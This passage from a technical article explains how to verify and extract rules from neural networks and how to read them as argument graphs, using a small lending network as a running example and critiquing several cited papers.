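- An oblique rule can also use weighted sums, such as 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 ≥ 2.5.
- An M-of-N rule requires at least, at most or exactly M of N conditions to be true.
- A monotonicity rule compares two inputs. For example, "an applicant with at least as much income, at least as good a repayment record and no larger a request never gets a lower score".

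This monotonicity rule is true of the lender's network. A higher income or a better record can't lower h1, and a higher income or a smaller request can't raise h2. The rule never determines a decision, but a refused applicant can learn from it which changes might help. Wurm shows that checking a monotonicity rule is no harder than checking an oblique rule on a network that runs two copies of the original side by side.

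Wurm asks whether a set of rules holds for the network, whether it is consistent, and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network could obey every rule in it. Consistency and exhaustiveness depend only on the rules, so someone without access to the weights can investigate both.

Rules can conflict even if they never cover the same input. For example, no ReLU network can satisfy both "the score is 0 when x1 < 0.5" and "the score is 1 when x1 ≥ 0.5", because its output is continuous. Wurm proves that some ReLU network satisfies all the rules if there is a gap between the conditions of every pair of rules and each conclusion allows at least one value.

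Wurm also proves a limit on how far rules can determine a network's numerical output. If a ReLU network satisfies a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, and the set is exhaustive, meaning that it determines the network's function, then the output must be constant. If the output varied, there would be a small box of inputs where it had a constant, non-zero slope and where each rule's condition either held throughout or failed throughout. A second network could shift every input inside this box slightly to one side, leave all other inputs in place, and then apply the original network. Every output it gave in the box would be one that the original network gave somewhere in the box, so it would satisfy the same rules. But it would compute a different function, so the rules would not be exhaustive.

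The proof relies on continuity, so it doesn't apply to class labels, which are not continuous. A finite set of oblique rules can determine all the lender's decisions, but not all its scores. Determining the scores too would require rules whose conclusions contain a formula in the inputs, such as y = 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 − 2, and Wurm's definition of a rule doesn't allow that.

### Why checking a rule is hard in the worst case

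Wurm proves that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for all four types of rule. The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

Any such formula can be turned into a network. The steps below use clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which limits z to the range from 0 to 1.

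1. Create one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each variable, compute clip(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and clip(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". At most one of them is above 0.
3. For each clause, add the values of its three literals and clip the sum.
4. If there are q clauses, output ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If the formula has a solution, entering that solution as zeros and ones gives every clause the value 1, so the output is 1 and the rule is false. If the formula has no solution, rounding the numbers in any input to 0 or 1 makes at least one clause false. That clause's three literals already had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause values add up to at most q − 1, the output is 0, and the rule is true. A program that could check this rule quickly for every such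 network could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

That shows the problem is hard, but completeness also requires it to belong to co-NP. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. For a false rule, Wurm's certificate lists which units are on, which are off, and which of the rule's conditions hold. The program then only has to solve a set of linear inequalities, which it can do efficiently. For the analyst's false rule, the certificate lists both units as on. The inequalities are then x1 ≥ 0.6, x2 ≥ 0.7, x3 ≥ x1 and 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 < 2.5, and the applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1) satisfies them.

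Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some true rules have no short proof in any proof system. Better software could shrink many of the enormous certificates that verifiers produce, but probably not all of them.

Some rules are easy to check even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Interval arithmetic, for example, proved the lender's repaired rule in four lines. The networks in the reduction encode logic puzzles, and training on loan data need not produce anything similar. The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no method is fast for every rule and every ReLU network, but it can't be used to estimate how long a particular proof will take.

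### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Completeness also doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. To get sharper estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. For 3SAT with n variables, this means at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

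Wurm's reduction would have been more informative if combined with the hypothesis that 3SAT needs exponential time. Checking a rule would then take time exponential in the number of units in the network, because that number grows in proportion to the number of variables and clauses in the formula, and a standard lemma lets us consider only formulas with few clauses per variable.

That argument failed in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on 26 October.

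Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis now need another argument, though some may still be true. Wurm's theorems never used the hypothesis, so co-NP-completeness still holds. An algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be far from polynomial. For example, 2^√n steps is less than exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is 2^100, or about 10^30.

The refutation also doesn't make verifiers faster. The reduction turns formulas into networks, so a faster algorithm for formulas doesn't automatically give one for networks. A network can be translated into a formula, but the formula may have far more variables than the network has units, which could cancel the gain. Szeider also calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

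### Proving a rule by contradiction

Thrun's validity interval analysis had to work with the computers and networks of the 1990s. To prove that every input in a box gets a certain class, it assumes that some input in the box gets the other class and looks for a contradiction.

1. Give every unit a range of possible values. The rule's condition sets the ranges for the inputs, and the opposite of its conclusion sets the range for the output.
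2. Work forward through the network. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest values compatible with the ranges in the neighbouring layers, and shrink its range to fit.
3. Work backward in the same way, so that the later ranges shrink the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until the ranges stop shrinking. If any range becomes empty, no input in the box can get the other class, so the rule is true.

Steps 2 and 3 use linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Plain interval arithmetic only works forward, and the backward step can add a lot of information. The lender's false rule, "if x1 ≥ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.7, approve", shows how. We assume that the network refuses someone in the box, so y < 0.5.

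- Working forward, h1 lies in [0.3, 1] and h2 in [0, 0.4].
- The refusal requires 2·h1 − h2 < 0.5. Since h2 is at most 0.4, h1 must be below 0.45. Since h1 is at least 0.3, h2 must be above 0.1.
- Working backward, x1 + x2 must be below 1.45, and x3 must exceed x1 by more than 0.1.
- Therefore x1 < 0.75, x2 < 0.85 and x3 > 0.7.

The ranges then stop shrinking. No range is empty, so the method can't prove the rule, which is in fact false. But it has proved that every failure lies in a box with less than 6% of the original volume, so an analyst would only need to search that box.

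The actual failures all have x1 below 0.7, so the bound of 0.75 is too loose. Thrun's method handles each layer of weights separately, so it doesn't account for a higher income raising h1 and lowering h2 at the same time. Thrun acknowledges that this can prevent the method from proving true rules. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, in the terms used for verifiers.

Thrun describes several ways to find rules worth checking. One starts from a single example, whose class is certain, and gradually widens a box around it for as long as the proof succeeds. Another starts with a general rule such as "everything is in class C" and splits it into narrower rules when the proof fails. Thrun also suggests learning a decision tree from the training data and checking its rules against the network.

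Thrun trained a small network with five hidden units to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. The rules extracted from it described which angles were safe and which would drive the arm into its table. Thrun generated them by widening boxes around random positions that no earlier rule covered.

| Rules extracted | Share of input space covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
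| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Some rules were simple and broad. One set only upper limits on two joint angles, 90.5° and 27.3°, and covered 17.1% of the space. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, the boxes had to be small. As with the lender's sloped boundary, no finite number of boxes can fill the space completely.

These rules are all true of the network, but the network is only a model of the arm. If its estimate of the tip's height is wrong, following a rule proven "safe" could still damage the robot.

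Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate sets of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

### Learning a rule first and proving it afterwards

Prophecy, a tool that grew out of 2019 work by Gopinath and colleagues, looks for rules about hidden units. For a ReLU network, the simplest of these rules specify which units must be on and which must be off.

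1. Run the network on a large set of inputs. For each one, record which units in a chosen layer are on and which class the network predicts.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from the on/off values.
3. Treat each path through the tree as a candidate rule, and discard any that has an exception in the data.
4. Rank the candidates by support, the number of inputs in the data that meet the rule's condition.
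5. Ask a verifier to prove the best candidates.
6. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix more units and try again. If this also fails, fix every unit in the layer to match one example. Discard the rule if the verifier still can't prove it.

A second version of the method starts from the complete on/off pattern of the network's units for one input. It frees whole layers, beginning with the last, until a proof fails, and then frees single units in the layer where it failed. This is the deletion algorithm from abductive explanations, applied to units instead of features.

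For the lender's applicant at (0.4, 0.2, 1), h1 is off and h2 is on. Freeing h2 is safe because y can't be above 0 when h1 is off, but freeing h1 is not safe. This gives the rule "if h1 is off, refuse", or in terms of the inputs, "if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, refuse". The rule covers half of all possible applicants, whereas the abductive explanations for this applicant fixed features at exact values.

On/off patterns alone can't produce an approval rule for this network, because the score can be barely above 0 even when h1 is on and h2 is off. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a version that also allows thresholds, so it could express the sound rule "if h1 ≥ 0.3 and h2 ≤ 0.1, approve".

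The two papers report many rules, and the evidence for them varies.

| Network | Rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | One rule about layer 5, after adding conditions | Proof within 5 minutes |
| Same network | 3,600 rules about inputs | Proofs, about a minute each |
| Same network | Further rules about inputs | No proof after 12 hours |
| MNIST, 100 ReLUs | 22 rules about inputs | Proofs, as part of the search |
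| MNIST, eight-layer convolutional | Rules for stopping the computation early | Accuracy on 5,000 images |
| MNIST, small convolutional | One rule for the digit 5 | Proof in 15 seconds, within a limited region |
| Same network | One rule for the digit 2 | Proof against six of nine other digits |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | Rules for when the model is right or wrong | Tests on further images |

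The collision avoidance network, from the ACAS Xu family, tells a drone whether to turn and in which direction. The learned rule about layer 5, whose conclusion was "no turn needed", matched 109,417 of the 384,221 inputs in the data. The researchers had to strengthen it twice before the verifier could prove it. When they used this rule as a step in another proof, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units. The rule they proved is therefore much narrower than the one they learned, and they don't report how many inputs it still matches.

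The 3,600 rules about inputs are narrow too. Together they account for 5,532 inputs in the data, about 1.5 each. Similarly, on MNIST, half of the 22 rules about inputs matched fewer than 20 of the 60,000 training images, and two matched only one image. Each rule covers infinitely many possible inputs around those examples, but a reader would need a great many rules to understand the network.

The researchers made the rules about inputs easier to read by fitting boxes inside the regions the rules describe. One such rule gives ranges for the distance, the bearing and the drone's speed, and fixes the other aircraft's speed and heading. Specialists in the system confirmed that some of these rules were new and valid. But the researchers also derived boxes from rules that the verifier hadn't proved, so the specialists' approval doesn't show that a rule was proved.

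Rules about hidden units can be useful even if nobody reads them. To prove that A implies B, a verifier can prove that A implies a rule's condition on layer 5, and that this condition implies B. For one property of the collision avoidance network, this cut the verification time from 31 minutes to 7. Verification of another property had timed out after 12 hours, but the researchers proved it by using patterns from earlier layers to divide the region. The first part took an hour, and the longest of the remaining jobs, which ran in parallel, took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

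The 2025 proof for the digit 5 is less impressive than it looks, because the rule mostly restates how the network chooses a digit. The network picks the digit with the highest score, and the rule sets thresholds on a layer of ten units that appear to be those scores. It requires the unit for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps the units for eight of the other digits below that. Only the comparison with 9 doesn't follow directly from the thresholds, because the rule lets the unit for 9 go as high as 2,664.

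The proof also covers only some of the images that match the rule. Gopinath and colleagues limited each pixel and each unit to the range found among the 4,332 training images that match the rule, so an image with one pixel outside its range could match the rule without being covered.

The rule for the digit 2 concerns an earlier layer, with 32 units, and is more informative. The verifier proved that the network never classifies an image in the region as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in total. This partial guarantee could be useful if those six mistakes are the ones that matter.

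Statistical tests were the only evidence for the larger networks. In the eight-layer MNIST network, using the rules to stop the computation early saved 22% of the time but reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. For CLIP, the researchers recorded 263,168 numbers for each of 497 images. The rules were right on every training image they matched, but on test images the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time and the rule for wrong answers 36%. With so many numbers and so few images, a decision tree can easily find patterns that hold only by chance.

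### Translating the whole network into rules

Prophecy proves selected rules. For a small network, we can instead list every on/off pattern of its units and write an exact rule for each. This works because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are on, and Gopinath and colleagues prove that each such region is convex. The lender's network has four patterns.

| h1 | h2 | Region | Score | Approve when | Share of applicants |
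|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x3 ≤ x1 | 0 | Never | 1/6 |
| Off | On | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x3 > x1 | x1 − x3 | Never | 1/3 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 > 1, x3 ≤ x1 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25 | 1/3 |
| On | On | x1 + x2 > 1, x3 > x1 | 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 − 2 | 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 ≥ 2.5 | 1/6 |

The approval conditions already imply that x1 + x2 is above 1, so the network's decisions reduce to two rules and a default:

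- If x3 ≤ x1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25, approve.
- If x3 > x1 and 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 ≥ 2.5, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

These rules are sound and exhaustive, and their fidelity is 100% on any distribution of inputs. They also explain the decision to each applicant fairly directly. Someone who asks for no more than their income needs income and repayment record to add up to 1.25, and anyone who asks for more has to meet a stricter test.

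However, n units allow up to 2^n patterns. The limit is about 10^30 for the small MNIST network, which has 100 ReLUs, and about 10^90 for the collision avoidance network, which has 300. Many of these patterns may be impossible, especially when there are few inputs. With three inputs, a single layer of 100 units can divide the space into at most 166,751 regions, which a computer can list but which are far too many for a person to read. With 784 pixels as inputs, the same layer can produce all 2^100 patterns.

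Merging regions that lead to the same decision can shorten the list, as it did for the lender, but finding the shortest list is also a hard problem. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman cite several papers that represent a whole network as an equivalent decision tree, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because a tree that branches on every unit can have 2^n leaves.

### Networks built for exact reading

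Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that an exact translation is easier to find. Binarized networks limit weights, and usually the values passed between units, to two numbers, such as −1 and +1. If the inputs are also yes-or-no values, the network is a logical function, and a program can try to compile it into a binary decision diagram. This diagram is like a decision tree that tests the inputs in a fixed order, except that branches merge when the rest of the decision is the same.

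With merging, a diagram can express the "5 of 10" rule in 30 questions instead of 252 ordinary rules, because it only has to track how many inputs so far have been true and how many false.

Once the diagram exists, checking a rule is quick. To check "if A and B are true, approve", a program follows only the branches where A and B are true and looks for any that end in a refusal. It can also count the inputs that lead to each decision, which gives exact percentages instead of estimates from samples.

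The hard step is compiling the network into a diagram. Wurm notes that any logical circuit translates efficiently into a Boolean network, which has on/off units and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The rule "the output is always 0" is true of that network exactly when the corresponding logical formula has no solution. Checking this rule on a finished diagram is trivial, so a compiler that was fast for every network would solve satisfiability efficiently, and P would equal NP. In practice, some diagrams become far too large to build, and their size can depend heavily on the order of the questions. Reducing the network's weights and inputs to two values also discards information and often lowers accuracy.

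Łukasiewicz networks keep inputs between 0 and 1, but training pushes their weights toward −1, 0 or 1. They are named after Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true. In this logic, "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" has the value min(1, a + b), and "not a" has the value 1 − a. A unit with the right weights and bias computes one of these operations exactly.

Both of the lender's hidden units happen to qualify. The formula for h1 is exactly "x1 and x2", and for h2 it is "x3 and not x1". The lender's decisions also match a complete logical formula, under which it approves when "(h1 or h1) and not h2" is at least 0.5. In this logic, repeating h1 in "h1 or h1" doubles its value, up to a maximum of 1. The formula is exact, but a reader who takes "or" in its everyday sense will misunderstand it.

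Leandro tested three ways of training such networks on six small datasets, with ten runs for each. Two of the methods always produced whole-number weights. The third produced them in every run on one dataset and in none on another. Across all methods and datasets, the highest average accuracy was 71.4%.

To match a logical operation, a unit needs a suitable bias as well as whole-number weights. When a unit doesn't match one, Leandro's procedure substitutes the formula that fits it best, and the translation is no longer exact. Only one of the extracted formulas needed no substitutions. It came from MONK-3, an artificial dataset about robots, and its accuracy was 97.2%. It classifies a robot as positive when it has neither a particular body shape nor a particular jacket colour.

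Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of 22 features and was 85.0% accurate on 61 test patients. But the method that produced it averaged 60.0% on this dataset, with no reported variation between runs, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The results show that a network can be an exact formula, but not yet that training will reliably find a good one.

### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

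A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each item. A rule with a fixed list of features suits it poorly because sequences can have any length. A finite automaton suits it better. It has a finite number of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and item, and a label on each state that marks whether the automaton accepts a sequence ending there.

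Suppose another lender's network reads a history of monthly payments, each paid or missed, and accepts histories with fewer than three missed payments. A four-state automaton describes this behavior completely, with states for zero, one, two, and three or more missed payments.

Researchers can learn such automata with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a particular sequence is accepted, and running the network answers it. L* uses the answers to identify histories that lead to the same future behaviour, and treats those as a single state. When its table of answers is complete, L* builds an automaton and makes an equivalence query, which tests whether the automaton matches the network on every sequence. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which L* uses to add states.

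If a finite automaton can describe the network, and membership and equivalence queries are answered correctly, L* finds the smallest such automaton. But running a recurrent network cannot confirm that an automaton is equivalent to it, because there are infinitely many input sequences. The usual substitute is to test a random sample of sequences, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of an exact one.

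The sample has to grow with every proposal, because each test is another chance to accept a wrong automaton. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, a tester can allow 2.5% for the first proposal and halve the allowance for each later one. To conclude that an automaton disagrees with the network on at most 1% of sequences, the tester then needs 368 agreements in a row for the first proposal and 988 for the tenth, compared with 299 for a rule set chosen in advance. Testing is therefore practical, but like a fidelity score, the guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the sample was drawn.

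For example, the lender's network might behave differently after 40 on-time payments in a row. If the tester generates histories by flipping a fair coin for each month, the chance that a history begins with such a run is about one in a trillion, although real customers pay on time for 40 months quite often.

An exact answer is possible under a strong assumption. Suppose the tester knows that some automaton with at most ten states describes the network, and the proposed automaton also has at most ten. If the proposed automaton and the network disagree at all, they must then disagree on some sequence of 18 items or fewer. With two possible items, there are 524,287 such sequences, and a computer can test them all. But testers rarely know such a limit. A network with real-valued states may count without any fixed maximum, for instance to check whether brackets balance, and then no finite automaton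 matches it on every sequence. Because L* needs only the network's answers, the method and its limits also apply to transformers that accept or reject sequences.

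## How can a neural network be read as a graph of arguments?

The argumentation approach keeps every unit and weight of the network, but relabels the units as arguments and the weights as attacks and supports between those arguments. Rule extraction instead produces a new description of the network, which someone then has to prove is true.

### Arguments, attacks and strengths

In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework, an argument is a point in a diagram, without any content. Whether it is accepted depends only on which points attack which. Suppose c attacks b, b attacks a, and nothing attacks c. We accept c and reject b. We also accept a, because c defends it against its only attacker.

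Later researchers added supports between arguments and gave arguments degrees of strength instead of only accepting or rejecting them. *Graduality in Argumentation* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) was an early step towards graded strengths. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) combines both ideas. It consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a starting strength for each argument, usually between 0 and 1.

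Two functions turn starting strengths into final ones. The aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers into one number, often by adding the supporters' strengths and subtracting the attackers'. The influence function then uses this number to raise or lower the argument's strength from its starting value.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about AI and jobs. The main argument, that the effect on employment is uncertain, starts with strength 0.5. An argument that automation will cause massive job losses attacks it with strength 0.9. Two cautious arguments about earlier technologies support the main argument with strengths 0.1 and 0.2. The aggregate is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6.

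Potyka proposed an influence function based on neural networks:

final strength = φ(ln(β / (1 − β)) + a)

Here β is the starting strength, a is the aggregate, and φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm reverses φ, so an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its starting strength. In the jobs example, the logarithm is 0 and the final strength is φ(−0.6), or about 0.35.

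Three other published methods give 0.19, 0.37 and 0.41 for the same debate. Alfano and colleagues report 0.62 for Potyka's method, but the formula as they state it gives 0.35, and a rise from 0.5 would make no sense when the attack outweighs the supports. People who write an argument graph by hand have to choose one of these methods, whereas a network's activation function already determines how strengths change.

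### Potyka's correspondence

A logistic unit adds its bias to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies φ. Potyka's formula does the same thing if the logarithm equals the bias, so the translation is direct:

- Each neuron becomes an argument.
- A positive weight becomes a support and a negative weight becomes an attack. The size of the weight multiplies the strength of the supporter or attacker.
- A bias of θ becomes a starting strength of φ(θ). For example, a bias of −1 becomes about 0.27.
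- An input's starting strength is its value.

Potyka's theorem has two parts. The first is that if the graph has no cycles, every argument has a final strength, and the network's ordinary forward pass computes all the strengths in linear time. This part covers every feedforward network with logistic units, because feedforward networks have no cycles.

In a graph with cycles, the program begins with the starting strengths and updates every argument repeatedly. Let P be the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument, and let W be the largest weight. The theorem guarantees that the strengths settle if W × P < 4. The 4 comes from the slope of the logistic function, which is never more than 1/4. If two sets of strengths differ by at most d before an update, they differ by at most d × W × P / 4 afterwards, so the differences shrink whenever W × P < 4.

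The theorem as worded bounds the weights only from above, but W has to be the largest absolute value of any weight. Otherwise, an argument that starts at 0.5 and attacks itself with weight −20 would meet the condition even though its strength alternates forever between almost 0 and almost 0.5.

The theorem also bounds the number of updates needed. To get within 0.01 of the final strengths, the bound is 7 updates when W × P is 2 and 182 when it is 3.9. Potyka's comment that larger weights and more parents reduce the number of updates contradicts this formula.

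The limit of 4 can barely be raised. Potyka describes six arguments in two groups, where each argument attacks its own group and supports the other. With weights of 0.7, W × P is 4.2, and the strengths end up alternating between two states. They still fail to settle when W × P is 4.02. In this example, the strengths do settle if they change continuously instead of in jumps.

### The lender's network as an argument graph

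The lender's network uses ReLU units, and its output is a plain weighted sum. Its graph has an argument for each input, one for each hidden unit, and one for "approve". Because h1 has a bias of −1, the graph also needs an argument T that is always fully accepted and attacks h1 with weight 1.

| Argument | Starting strength | Supporters (weight) | Attackers (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | The applicant's values | None | None |
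| T | 1 | None | None |
| h1 | 0 | x1 (1), x2 (1) | T (1) |
| h2 | 0 | x3 (1) | x1 (1) |
| Approve | 0 | h1 (2) | h2 (1) |

For the refused applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1), the strengths of h1, h2 and "approve" are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the same values the network computes.

The graph separates two ways income helps this applicant. Income supports h1, which supports approval, and attacks h2, which attacks approval. An extra 0.1 of income would add 0.2 to the score through h1 and 0.1 by weakening h2. The feature score of 3 for income combines both effects.

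The strengths here are on the network's own scale and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so we can't read them as degrees of belief. For example, approval has strength 1.4 for the first applicant and −0.6 for the applicant at (0.4, 0.2, 1).

### Biases when the activation function has no inverse

T is necessary because Potyka's way of handling biases doesn't work for ReLU. The logistic function has an inverse, so we can recover the bias from the starting strength. ReLU sends −1, −5 and every other negative number to 0, so we can't recover the bias from a starting strength of 0.

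Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) extended the correspondence to other activation functions in *SpArX*. Their extension is correct for strictly increasing functions, since these have inverses. For ReLU, they define a substitute inverse that leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps all other numbers to 0. They then state that the graph's strengths always equal the network's outputs, including for ReLU.

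The lender's network is a counterexample. Under the translation, h1 has a starting strength of ReLU(−1) = 0, so the bias disappears and h1's final strength is x1 + x2. For the applicant at (1, 0, 0), the network gives h1 = 0 and a score of 0, so the loan is refused. The translated graph gives h1 a strength of 1 and approval a strength of 2, so the loan is approved. The proof assumes that reversing ReLU(b) gives back b, which is false for every negative bias.

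The mistake is easy to repair. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) treats each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1, which is the role T plays in the table. Another repair allows negative starting strengths and adds them directly to the aggregate, but a starting strength of −1 is hard to interpret as a strength.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, a paper about compressing networks before turning them into argument graphs, repeat the substitute inverse.

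### What the exactness provides

If the biases are handled correctly, the graph is guaranteed to give the same output as the network, and the same value for every hidden unit, on every input. Proving this doesn't require a verifier, because the graph is the network redrawn.

The lender's two networks give the same output for every input, but they have different graphs, and each graph is faithful to its own network.

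However, the guarantee doesn't answer most questions about the network. For example, the graph shows that income and repayment record support h1, but not whether the two together are enough for approval whatever the applicant requests. Answering that still requires a verifier. Wurm proved that checking a rule on a network is co-NP-complete, and because the translation is so quick, checking it on an argument graph must be as hard in the worst case.

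The graph is also as large as the network. One of the networks that Ayoobi and colleagues trained has 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. With two outputs, its graph has 132 arguments and 4,100 attacks and supports, not counting any added for biases. Potyka had warned about this size and density. He saw more promise in having people write a small argument graph from what they already know, then adjusting its strengths and weights with the methods used to train networks. Ayoobi and colleagues instead shrink the network before translating it into a graph.

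### Networks as weighted conditionals

Giordano describes a related reading in which each unit is a concept and each connection is a weighted statement of the form "typical C's are D's". In her example, typical birds fly (weight 20), have wings (50) and have feathers (50), while typical penguins are birds (100), are black (50) and fly (−70). Opus, a penguin that has wings and feathers but doesn't fly, scores 100 as a bird. Reddy, a red bird that has all three features, scores 120 and is therefore the more typical bird.

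For the lender, the statements about approval are "typical approvals satisfy h1", with weight 2, and "typical approvals satisfy h2", with weight −1. An applicant's degree of membership in a concept is the activation function applied to the weighted sum, which again reproduces the forward pass. Giordano's definitions require degrees between 0 and 1, so the lender's score would need rescaling.

With this version, a program can check general statements about the network by running it on a finite set of inputs and testing whether the most typical members of one concept belong to another. The result is exact, but only for those inputs.

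Statements about typical cases can also leave out the cases people care about. If the set includes applicants from every part of the cube, the most typical approved applicants have the maximum income and the best repayment record, and they score 2 whatever they request. "Typical approved applicants have the maximum income" is then true of the network, but an applicant close to the threshold learns nothing from it.

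### Is a hidden neuron an argument?

An argument, in the ordinary sense, has premises that someone can dispute. The lender's hidden units happen to fit this description. We could state h2 as "this applicant is asking for more than their income", and the applicant could reply that the lender recorded their income incorrectly. A unit that combines 50 numbers from the previous layer usually doesn't correspond to a statement that someone could dispute.

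One reply comes from Dung's definition, which characterizes an argument only by its relations to other arguments. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) take this view in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, writing that in some frameworks "anything may amount to an argument" if it stands in such relations. They are right by definition, but Dung meant to isolate the structure of a debate whose participants already knew what they were saying, and a hidden layer has no participants who could supply the content.

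Kim and Lee object to the starting strengths. These are supposed to measure an argument before anything attacks or supports it, but a network's initial weights are random. That objection is weak, since a trained bias is fixed before any applicant arrives. A better objection is that the bias depends on how we code the inputs. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income shortfall, s = 1 − x1, instead of income. The same two units become

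h1 = ReLU(x2 − s)

h2 = ReLU(x3 + s − 1)

The bias of −1 has moved from h1 to h2, but every applicant gets the same decision as before. The move changes the starting strengths of both arguments, so a starting strength does not measure how credible an argument is on its own.

Structured argumentation, a branch of formal argumentation, gives arguments premises and conclusions, but it offers limited help with argument strength. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) notes that there is no standard method for deriving an argument's starting strength from its structure, and *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) reports that graded strengths in structured argumentation have only recently received attention.

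Researchers have therefore tried either giving the hidden units labels that people can read or removing those units from the debate.

### Deep Argumentative Explanations

Albini and colleagues build a graph for one prediction at a time, with labels for the hidden parts.

1. Choose which neurons, or groups of neurons, will appear in the graph, and link those that have a path between them in the network.
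2. Decide which links count as attacks and which as supports, and give each argument a strength calculated from the network.
3. Select the strongest arguments and present them in a form that the intended users can understand.

The graph can leave out whole layers, so it doesn't recompute the network's output. Instead, the researchers choose argument strengths that have stated properties. In their text and image examples, an argument's strength is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers.

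The method was applied to three kinds of network. The first assigns news articles to topics, and its graph links words to 20 filters and the filters to the predicted topic. The strengths in this graph come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. The second is the image classifier VGG-16. Its graph for a single photograph has up to 1,472,224 arguments, but users see only eight filters. The third predicts reoffending from criminal records. Its graph also marks a support as critical if the supported unit would switch off without it.

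The formal definitions ignore biases, which matters for the lender. With the strengths used for the criminal records, income and repayment record support h1 with 1.2 and 1.4, a total of 2.6, for the applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1). But h1 supports approval with only 0.6. The bias accounts for the difference of 2, and no argument in the graph represents the bias.

Albini and colleagues describe the news classifier's filters as "basically 'black-boxes'" to users. They label each filter with a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most in a sample of 1,000 training articles. The labels summarize only that sample, so a filter may respond to something else in a new article.

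To test the explanations, the researchers compared pairs of similar inputs, such as an article and a version translated into French and back. Even when the predicted probability changed by less than 5%, the activations of the hidden units in the graph differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average, depending on the network. Similar inputs and outputs therefore don't guarantee similar computation. Keeping only the pairs whose activations differed by less than 20% reduced the average difference in the hidden arguments' strengths by 32.2% to 55.8%.

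This property is called deep fidelity, but it is a test of consistency, not truth. The strengths are calculated from the activations, so similar activations should give similar strengths. A method that swapped every attack with a support would do equally well on the test.

The human study recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the news classifier, which chooses among four topics.

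| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the topic that fits a filter's word cloud | Over 97% chose a topic that the filter strongly supports |
| Choose which of four phrases matches a word cloud | 65.5% correct, against 25% by guessing |
| Predict the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker | Over 80% correct |
| Choose which of two words supports a filter | 85% correct |

Participants also said these explanations gave more insight into the network than those from LIME or SHAP. They trusted these explanations more than SHAP's, but the difference in trust from LIME's was not statistically significant.

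People without technical training could clearly make sense of the word clouds. But the study used only articles that the network had classified with over 95% confidence, and several tasks used only those it had also classified correctly. With such articles, a participant who knows what sports news looks like can often give the expected answer without learning anything about the network. The study didn't test whether people could use the explanations to notice the network's mistakes.

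### Training cases as arguments

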